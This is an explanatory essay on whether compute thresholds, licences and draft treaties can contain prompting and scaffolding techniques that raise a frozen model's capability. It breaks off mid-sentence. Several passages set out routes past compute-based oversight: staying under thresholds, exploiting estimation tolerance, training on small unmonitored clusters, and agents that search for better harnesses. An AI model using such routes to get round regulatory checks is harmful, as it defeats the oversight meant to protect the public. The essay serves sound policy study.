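# Can licences and compute caps contain published prompting and scaffolding techniques?

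## What the techniques are and why a compute cap does not register them

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, a process in which computers adjust them over weeks or months until the model predicts text well. If the developer then lets people use the model without changing its weights further, the model is called frozen. Training is expensive and takes many specialised chips, so proposals to regulate the most capable ("frontier") models tend to start with training. A licence would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing such a model. A compute cap would forbid training that uses more than a fixed amount of computation.

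A frozen model can still become more capable. Users find prompts that get better answers. Programmers connect it to a search engine, give it somewhere to keep notes, or run it twenty times and keep the best attempt. These techniques circulate as papers and free software, and most need little or no further training. Some people conclude that nobody can contain the techniques, so regulators have to assume that users will apply them to the full. Others want to restrict their development and publication. A third group thinks their spread is tolerable because the model and the computing power behind it limit what the techniques can achieve. Which view is right depends partly on what the techniques are and what the rules measure.

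### What a licence or cap attaches to

The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, says this measure is useful because no model can be trained without compute, the quantity is objective, developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. It adds that a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. The article recommends training compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

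The two main laws, in the European Union and California, let developers exceed a compute threshold but impose duties on those that do. Neither jurisdiction has a licence or a cap in the strict sense, though some treaty proposals would make such a threshold an outright ceiling.

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

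California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

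The duties therefore attach to a developer, a training run or a model. A prompt is none of these, and neither is a program that an outsider writes to call the model.

### Which later training the two laws count

These laws can count more than the first big training run. Estimates of training compute usually cover only that run, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the EU threshold, also includes computation for all methods meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic data.

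The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) go further, treating everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider whose model starts below the threshold has to keep tracking the total compute. If the provider trains the model on synthetic data that it keeps private, the compute used to generate that data also counts, including compute used for data it discarded.

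Under the guidelines, a provider may also leave out the compute used for testing, for making synthetic data that anyone can download, and for the original training of a larger "teacher" model from which a smaller one learns. Providers may also omit compute that improved the model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that led to a more efficient training method.

The rule is much looser for outsiders. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold.

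SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other "material modifications" by the developer. It is less clear how the law treats a company that builds on somebody else's model. It defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used", which suggests that a small fine-tuner does not inherit the original developer's total. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a new regulated model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original.

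Some arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. The Commission's guidelines approximate the training compute of a typical language model as

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. Its total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. If its provider later spends another tenth of that on further training, the total rises to 9.9 × 10^24 and the model is still under. An outsider could spend almost 3 × 10^24 before becoming its provider. And the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a modest training recipe can disappear inside the tolerance of the measurement.

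### Five kinds of enhancement

The standard survey of these techniques is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It sorts what it calls post-training enhancements into five kinds and estimates, for each example, the one-time cost of any extra training and the added cost of running the model.

| Kind | Example | One-time training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
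|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: asking the model to work step by step | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | Tree of thoughts: a program has the model propose and rate partial solutions, and searches among them | none | 100 times |
| Solution choice | Verification: a second, trained model rates 100 candidate answers and the best one goes forward | about 0.05% | 200 times |
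| Data | Fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and mathematical texts | about 10% | unchanged |

Prompting means changing the text that goes into the model. A scaffold is the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and a working loop. Many recent sources call it a harness. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a scaffold often generates several answers and picks one.

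In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and the largest example used about a tenth, far below the Commission's one-third rule. These figures are from 2023, and a developer who now runs long reinforcement learning may use much more. Prompts and scaffolds needed no training in the examples with a compute estimate. Most of the enhancements whose effect Davidson and colleagues could estimate improved performance on the relevant benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. With such an enhancement, the imaginary model just under the EU line would perform on that benchmark like a model well above it.

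### A loop, step by step

One of the simplest scaffolds is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), which researchers at Princeton and Google published in 2022. Suppose a user asks what year the architect of the Sydney Opera House died, and the model cannot reliably answer unaided.

1. A short program sends the model a text. It contains the question and some instructions: think aloud, then write one of two commands, "search" with a term or "finish" with an answer.
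2. The model writes that it first needs the architect's name, followed by the command to search for "Sydney Opera House".
3. The program finds the command in the output, looks the term up in an online encyclopedia and copies the opening paragraph. The model itself has not touched the internet. It has only produced some text, which the program treats as an order.
4. The program adds the model's output and the paragraph to the end of the original text and sends the whole thing back.
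5. The model, which now has the name Jørn Utzon in front of it, writes a command to search for him. The program looks him up and adds the result.
6. On the third call the model writes "finish" with the year 2008, and the program stops.

In symbols, let $x_t$ be the text at step $t$, $\theta$ the weights, $y_t$ the model's output and $r_t$ the result that the program fetches. Then

$$y_t = f_\theta(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t \oplus y_t \oplus r_t$$

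where $\oplus$ means joining texts end to end. The text has a time index and the weights have none. Training would replace $\theta$ with new values, and nothing here does that. Everything the system "learns" during the task sits in the growing text, and it is gone when the program deletes the text.

The loop does use computation, roughly 2*P* operations per token, which is a third of what training takes per token. If the imaginary model processes 20,000 tokens for this question, it uses about 4 × 10^15 operations, less than a billionth of its training compute. *The role of compute thresholds* points out that the total over hundreds of millions of users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, but this compute is used to run the model and does not count towards the training total. In the EU, the loop's compute starts to count only if the provider saves the transcripts, keeps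 them private and trains the model on them.

### Code, recipes and skill

For a regulator the five categories are less useful than a division by what a person needs in order to apply the technique.

Some of these techniques are text and code that anyone can use with a frozen model. They include prompts, scaffolds like ReAct, and the simpler ways of choosing among answers, such as taking the most common one. A compute cap does not register their use, however large the effect.

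Other techniques require further training. These include all data enhancements, trained verifiers, and tool use in the manner of Toolformer. The compute this training uses can count toward a cap, at least when the model's own developer does the training, though the amounts are often too small to push a model over the threshold. Tool use shows why the five categories do not settle the legal question, since Toolformer changes a model's weights to get it to use a search engine, and ReAct gets the same behaviour with a page of instructions. Similarly, some published methods for making a model reason at length train it, whereas others only change what happens while it runs.

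The rest is practical skill that nobody has written down, such as knowing how to describe a tool so that the model uses it correctly, or which failures are worth fixing. People take this skill with them when they change jobs. The Commission excludes "lessons learnt by humans" from the compute count, so the skill is left out even where a company used a lot of compute to acquire it.

EU law does have other ways to take a scaffold into account. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk below the threshold, and Recital 111 lists the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to among the criteria. In its answers on AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk notes that these factors can be decisive. But designation is a decision about one model at a time, and somebody has to notice first that the model has become more capable. The guidelines on outside modifiers have a similar gap. In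 principle a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing a model's capabilities, which a good scaffold might do, yet the indicative test is training compute, where a scaffold scores zero. (It is also doubtful that a scaffold modifies the model at all. In the Act's terms it is part of the AI *system* built on the model.)

### Models that a regulator checks only once

The problem is greatest when a regulator tests a model once and relies on the result for years. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, scaffolds, tools or light training. A test before licensing measures only what the testers managed to elicit at the time. The difference between that result and what better elicitation would produce is the elicitation gap, and it can widen after the test with no change to the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the 2023 survey,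 concluded in its summary that deployed models will keep improving as people find and refine enhancements. A regulator can anticipate a new model because it requires a new training run, but an old model with a better scaffold has the same weights and compute total as on the day it was licensed.

Duties that continue after release partly address this. The provider of a model above the EU threshold must assess risks throughout the model's life. SB 53 is weaker here. It requires a new transparency report for a new model or a "substantially modified version", and large developers define in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough. An outsider's scaffold is unlikely to qualify. However, the catastrophic risks a large developer must assess still include harm that a model causes in combination with other software, provided the model materially contributed.

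Providers of general-purpose models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, interprets this grace period as also covering modified versions that were on the market by the earlier date. Scaffolds around a model from early 2025 can therefore improve for more than two years before the Act's duties for such models begin.

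How a developer can respond to a new technique also depends on who holds the weights. Users reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, so the provider can test the model again and restrict or withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

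## The case that the techniques cannot be held back

A regulator who tests a model once, before release, depends on somebody finding out what the model can do. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is getting harder, and is the best starting point for the view that nobody can contain the techniques. It is a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, so it argues for a policy and reports no new measurements. Nine of its eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

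The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Oversight before release works only if the developer can find a model's dangerous capabilities and limit them.
2. A growing share of what AI systems can do comes from things people add outside the model.
3. These additions cost little beside a training run, so far more people can make them.
4. Once people know the recipe for a scaffold, it spreads.
5. Developers therefore cannot foresee everything that users will get their models to do.

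Someone who accepts all five steps is close to concluding that regulators must assume full use of every technique. If nobody can stop people from copying existing techniques or predict the next one, a regulator can only plan on users having both the existing techniques and the next one. Goemans and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they never discuss restricting publication.

### Gains from outside the model

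Goemans and colleagues call these improvements "non-model gains" and sort them by what the user adds. An inference gain comes from spending more computation while the model runs, such as by letting it reason longer or try many times. A systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow use. An asset gain comes from combining the model with something its developer lacked, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's expertise in nuclear physics. They expect later gains from putting models in robots, models that keep learning after release, and large numbers of AI systems interacting.

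The claim about copying fits only systems gains well. A user pays for an inference gain again at every use, and an asset gain stays with the few organisations that hold the asset. A scaffold, however, is mostly code and text, and Goemans and colleagues write that a known recipe for one "proliferates freely". They give no citation for this, although it is the most important step here.

Inference gains matter because they help weaker models catch up. In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights performed on par with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini once researchers had it repeatedly combine its candidate answers into better ones. In another, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If an open-weight model can close the gap this way, someone with bad intentions does not need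 to get past a hosted model's safeguards.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) had already warned that this undermines compute thresholds. Ord also noted that performance tends to plateau, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might waste most of it. Getting past a plateau takes substantial work by researchers. The expense of that work helps containment, but only one group has to do it.

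The main example of systems gains is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers). Outside teams have since built similar systems. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it for espionage.

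Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that building and testing complicated scaffolds takes expertise and computing power, but they reply that actors with few resources have done it. Their examples are largely specialist security researchers, so there is little evidence that an amateur could do the same from scratch. The argument is stronger for an amateur who copies an existing scaffold.

They also concede that most systems built on frontier models do not extend what AI can do, and that standard tools and prompts no longer affect safety. They worry about a small number of unusually good scaffolds.

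### What developers and testers miss

There is decent evidence for the fifth step. In late 2025 Poetiq, an outside company, published a scaffold for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, verified that the scaffold raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported a similar improvement with the same scaffold on Claude Opus 4.5, a competitor's model. Google could presumably have found this scaffold, but had not built it into the model it released.

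Sometimes a much smaller change is enough. OpenAI staff were puzzled when their GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness did not keep the model's earlier reasoning or compress long histories, and that switching on both tripled the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a similar gap between harnesses for the successor model. OpenAI worked out what was wrong with the Sol result, but the outside tester had the low score, and a licensing authority would usually be an outside tester too.

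Researchers who evaluate models acknowledge that their tests may understate what the models can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models with a single ReAct-style scaffold and presents its results as a conservative lower bound, since better scaffolds could change them substantially. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time, but they accept that even this might miss some of what users will find.

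### Why copying costs so little

The economic part of the case dates back to Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1989), which separated two properties of a good. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a machine or an hour of an engineer's time. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A design is nonrival because people can use it as often as they like once it exists. Copying it also costs very little compared with creating it. Romer later shared a Nobel prize for the theory of growth built on this idea.

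Let *A* be the stock of techniques and *X* all the rival inputs, which here means chips, electricity, paid access to a model and skilled people. Romer's replication argument is that

$$F(A, \lambda X) = \lambda F(A, X)$$

where *F* is output and $\lambda$ is any multiple. Someone who wants to run ten times as many agents needs ten times the chips or the budget, but still only one copy of the scaffold. And if anyone improves *A*, everybody who gets the improvement can do more with the *X* they already have. A cap on training compute restricts one use of *X* and leaves *A* alone.

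This is a good argument that techniques are easy to spread, but it does not show that nobody can hold them back, because nonrival goods can still be excludable. Romer's own example, the code for a computer program, counts against the stronger claim, since its owner can protect it through law, encryption or copy protection. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, likewise notes that patents may restrict the use of an idea that any number of people could technically use at once.

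Publication makes it hard to exclude people from using the techniques. Encryption can protect a scaffold that a company keeps on its own servers, but not one that strangers have already downloaded. The economics therefore supports the narrower claim that the techniques can be controlled only before release, unless the law can stop people from using what they already have.

Unlike published techniques, the unwritten skill of building good scaffolds is not easy to copy, because training a second person takes about as much effort as training the first.

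Goldfarb and Tucker's *Digital Economics* (2019) lists lower tracking costs, alongside lower replication costs, among the main economic effects of digital technology. Easier tracking helps the provider of a hosted model, who can see every prompt that a scaffold sends, but not the developer of an open-weight model.

### Rediscovery without copying

Secrecy can prevent copying, but it cannot contain techniques if other people can find them independently. Goemans and colleagues say little about this, but work from 2026 considerably strengthens their case by showing that AI agents can now do much of the search for such techniques.

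In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a folder with the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and asked it to write better ones. A typical run tried about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds, without changing the model inside the harness. One resulting harness raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 percentage points across five models not used in the search. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved.

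Developing a scaffold can also be very cheap. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent revised its own instructions and tools over ten generations, using only the records of its earlier revisions. It never saw the benchmark tasks and had no network access. The search cost $4.03 and produced a scaffold with which the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 73 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. That tied with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which was the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison.

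The $4.03 makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the researchers' time and the starting agent was adapted from published code. Some of the score also came from letting the model reason for longer. With the ordinary settings, the same scaffold solved 65 tasks, against 58 for the starting agent. Still, solving seven more tasks for $4.03 is a serious problem for anyone hoping to contain scaffolds by keeping the good ones secret.

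*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) provides some evidence that such searches converge. It evolved coding harnesses separately for eight programming languages and three models, and the resulting harnesses shared many general working habits, though they used different commands. The search procedure was the same each time, which may explain part of the agreement. The agents in all these experiments also run on models trained on a great deal of public writing, probably including papers about scaffolds. The experiments therefore show that someone with a good coding agent can find techniques without copying a particular scaffold, but not what would happen if nobody had ever published any techniques.

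### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that a scaffold can only draw out what the model is capable of. Big Sleep and most other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so perhaps the model is still the right thing to regulate.

Some recent results favour the objection. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compared four coding harnesses on automated research tasks and found only minor differences between them when the model was the same, while the choice of model mattered more. But all four were capable general-purpose harnesses, so the comparison does not show how much better a model performs with a good scaffold than with a poor one or none. Differences can be larger on other tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that switching scaffolds can change a model's result on a standard software-engineering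 test by up to 15%. ARC Prize noted that loops like Poetiq's need a base model that already has knowledge of the domain.

In their reply, Goemans and colleagues largely grant the point about the ceiling. Their concern is the floor, the capability that almost anyone can get. Suppose that last year only the best hosted models were capable enough for some kind of cyberattack. If a free scaffold lifts a downloadable model to that level, many more people can carry out the attack, even though the best system is no better. Model-level rules would then still be useful, but regulators would need other measures as well.

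The reply is a good one if scaffolds lift weaker models over the thresholds that matter, but Goemans and colleagues do not measure whether they do. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) offers a little support. In its experiments, strong models wrote scaffolds for two weaker models, and the weaker of the two gained more. However, the experiments tested reasoning about what other people believe, and on one test the best scaffolds largely reduced the benchmark to a set of rules. Finding flaws in unfamiliar software is probably harder to reduce to rules. Goemans and colleagues also suggest that complex scaffolds may help strong models most, in which case the strongest models would pull further ahead even as weaker ones improved.

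### Remedies beyond the model

None of the paper's remedies involves suppressing a technique. Goemans and colleagues would keep the existing checks on models and add further layers, though they acknowledge obstacles to most of these additions.

System governance would give duties to companies whose products are much more capable than the models underneath, such as a third-party coding agent. These companies would test their own systems and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. The difficulty is picking out the few that matter from a huge number of harmless applications. (Google DeepMind, as a model developer, would also be sharing responsibility with others under this arrangement.)

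Entity governance applies to the whole organisation. It could require internal reporting channels, safety committees or a review of any new scaffold that produces unexpected capabilities, and a stricter version would require registration or authorisation. Goemans and colleagues warn that it works poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development, that licensing may protect incumbents, and that compliance can become a formality.

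Agent governance would limit what AI agents may access, give them unique identifiers and set rules for how they communicate. Goemans and colleagues want better tests of groups of agents first. They name no particular obstacle to this layer, but an obvious one is that people who run their own copy of a model can leave the identifier off.

Cloud governance works through the companies that rent out computing power, and Goemans and colleagues describe several problems with it. Identity checks on customers may conflict with privacy rules. Automated scanning for misuse may not be legally or commercially viable at the necessary scale. Providers could also look for unusual spikes in computation, but an attacker's usage may look like that of ordinary customers. The researchers think combining these signals is more promising than relying on any one of them.

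The last layer Goemans and colleagues describe is societal resilience, which means making attacks harder to complete and easier to recover from. One of their examples is the US requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. They argue that resilience is needed alongside the other layers because those may fail or take years to mature.

Someone can download an open-weight model and a published scaffold and run both on their own hardware, without involving a system provider, supervised organisation or cloud company. Resilience is the only one of the five that does not depend on finding this person or securing their cooperation, which is why people who hold this view tend to recommend preparing for the techniques.

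Goemans and colleagues also want developers to monitor code repositories, research papers, social media and benchmark leaderboards, and to retest released models when somebody finds a better technique. This monitoring depends on people continuing to publish. A restriction that led people to keep their techniques private would keep them from some of the people who might misuse them, but developers would also lose their warning of new techniques.

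## The case for restricting research and publication

Some people agree that better methods can erode a compute cap and conclude that governments should restrict the methods too. The most detailed such proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), possibly for decades. It defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing AI models.

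Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for this. The draft is still useful because it puts a research ban into legal language, so readers can check whether the ban would cover a new scaffold.

### Why a cap on training is not enough

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. It would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. For runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

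To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

The limit for post-training is lower because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop them from making large changes to the models through training. Capable frozen models would therefore remain available to anyone who wanted to build a scaffold around them.

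Why restrict research as well? AI improves through more computation and through better algorithms, so if governments limit only the computation, progress continues through the algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a capability takes $C_0$ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it takes

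$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this would take less than fourteen months. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train the model in about a week without telling the authorities. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would also have to find ever smaller clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult below about 100 chips. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

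Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut compute requirements about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They are especially worried about a future innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning or of computation while the model runs, because it might come with little warning. A very good scaffold or reasoning recipe would be such an innovation.

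Even a tight compute cap would probably allow much algorithmic research to continue. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations in pre-training (the first, large training run) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original experiments used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, which is half of what the treaty leaves unmonitored. A quarter needed a negligible number of operations. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the actual research used more compute, though researchers under a cap would also use it more sparingly. The catalogue does not cover post-training or scaffolds, which probably need even less compute to develop.

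### What the treaty would forbid

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four areas:

- training methods that significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop it
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
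- better chip designs

Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities.

A Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled Research could continue under monitoring. Banned Research would be illegal, and member states could not assist or share it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. They would also be responsible for preventing these activities within their jurisdictions. If the division banned a technique, a code-sharing site would presumably have to take it down. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy and past controls on cryptography as precedents.

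Article IX deals with enforcement. Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report a restricted discovery they made by accident. International verification could include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors embedded in high-risk organisations. Another version of the treaty is on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article IX of that version would also allow monitoring of the researchers' whereabouts.

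Whether this is practical depends on how many people the authorities have to watch. Scher and colleagues give several estimates:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | millions or tens of millions |

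The 5,000 is a rough figure. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six models, 2,708 in total, and then allowed for companies that do not publish such lists. They conclude that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, so governments could track a significant fraction of them.

### Whether a new scaffold would be restricted

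If somebody wrote a scaffold that made a downloadable model much better at AI research, the compute limits would not apply. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters (its weights), and the scaffold does not change them. The approved list of techniques would not apply either, because it covers only training runs above 10^22 FLOP.

That leaves the research ban. The relevant item in Article VIII covers "methods for training", and a scaffold is not one. Article II also defines the phrase "methods used to create frontier models". The definition includes post-training but excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, "such as prompting". A scaffold would be excluded on the same grounds. (The definition has less effect than one might expect, because Article VIII in the 2025 report never uses the phrase.)

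In their notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in the algorithms used for inference, which means running a trained model. A program that has a model generate 100 answers and picks the best is an inference algorithm in the ordinary sense, and so is one that searches among partial solutions. Under the notes, the ban would cover these techniques, but the article's list does not include them.

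One of two ways to reconcile the texts is to treat the list as incomplete. Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance toward ASI and says this "includes" the four areas. A lawyer could argue that the general wording covers an unusually powerful scaffold even though it does not cover an ordinary one.

The Research Controls division can also change the rules later by redefining restricted research. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can make such a change immediately, but it lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change.

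The notes to Article XIII suggest that Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring these techniques. Their example is a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. They want the technical body to track such progress, and the body's findings could then lead to lower thresholds or a wider research ban.

On the most natural reading, therefore, an ordinary new scaffold would be legal when the treaty took effect, but an exceptional one might become restricted once officials noticed it. By then it would probably be public, and people would have copies.

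Research on reasoning recipes that involve training clearly falls under Article VIII if the improvement is large enough, however little compute it uses. The compute limits would miss many of these recipes. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning it with 0.1% as much, the share that Toolformer needed, would take 4 × 10^21 FLOP and require no approval. The research ban would cover a modern Toolformer but probably not a modern ReAct.

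### How other drafts handle the problem

The wording on the book's website sounds broader. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* restricts improvements to model capabilities or to the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use", as well as all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The word "use" seems to fit scaffolds well. However, the clause applies only to methods used to create frontier models, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines these with the same exclusion for prompting. Research also counts as restricted only if it meets one of the listed conditions. A new scaffold is therefore more clearly legal under this version, even though the wording sounds stricter. The unused definition in the 2025 report is probably left over from this text.

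Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty contains a general ban on activities that materially advance toward ASI, but the ban is limited to activities "as described in this Treaty". Whether it covers scaffolds therefore depends on the same definitions.

MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* quotes the 2025 report's clause about training methods but does not mention prompting or inference algorithms in its account of Article VIII. A politician who read only the summary would therefore have little reason to think the ban might extend to scaffolds.

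An older draft, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and regulation from 10^21. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance in algorithms, methodologies, architectures or techniques that makes advanced AI cheaper to develop or more capable, which clearly includes a better scaffold. But none of the treaty's obligations uses the term, so the definition restricts nothing. Article III instead recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time, partly because of new prompting techniques, and has governments review the cap at least once a year.

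Lowering the cap would do more under Miotti's treaty than under MIRI's. Miotti would ban the possession and use of AI systems above the cap as well as their development, so a lower cap would outlaw some existing models. MIRI's thresholds apply to training runs, so if governments lowered them, people could still run every existing model with any scaffold. Miotti's draft also prohibits human-level AI regardless of how much compute went into it.

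In theory, this is a better answer to new scaffolds, because if a scaffold makes a group of models too dangerous, governments can ban the models without having to ban the scaffold. This might work for hosted models, but for open-weight models governments would have to find everyone who had downloaded a copy, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible.

### Slowing research without catching everyone

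The best argument for a research ban is that it can work even if some people break it. Scher and colleagues point out that most researchers want to obey the law and have a proper job. If frontier AI research became a crime, companies would stop funding it, universities would stop teaching it, and many researchers would move to other work. A few might continue in secret, but with less money, fewer colleagues and no conferences.

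Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on such research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people find the enforcement credible. But even the upper end would make a big difference. If progress were proportional to effort, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to

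$$3^{0.1} \approx 1.12$$

with a tenth of the effort, and the hundredfold reduction in compute that would otherwise take about four years would take about 42. This is probably too optimistic, because researchers in a large field duplicate a lot of each other's work, and a smaller field would waste less. Still, stretching four years to even ten or fifteen would be very valuable to a government that wanted more time.

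This is a good reply to the objection that a restriction is useless if some people can evade it. It is strongest for research that needs an institution, such as developing a new training method and testing it at scale.

Scher also lists 28 ways to check compliance, including search warrants, sting operations and review of papers before publication. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem most useful for finding secret projects. For known AI companies, Scher favours automated review of their code and of what they run on their chips. People who defy the ban openly are easier to catch because they publish their results.

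One of these methods suits training research particularly well. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for previously unknown techniques. A secret group might invent a better training algorithm on a few chips, but it could not use it on a large monitored cluster without exposing itself.

### Why scaffolds are harder to restrict

A developer can build a scaffold by running an existing model, without a large training run, so this inspection would not find the scaffold. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Someone with an open-weight model could do the work on a cluster small enough to stay outside the monitored facilities. Inspectors could look for scaffold research in what people run on monitored chips, but Scher thinks this kind of monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually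 all the relevant clusters.

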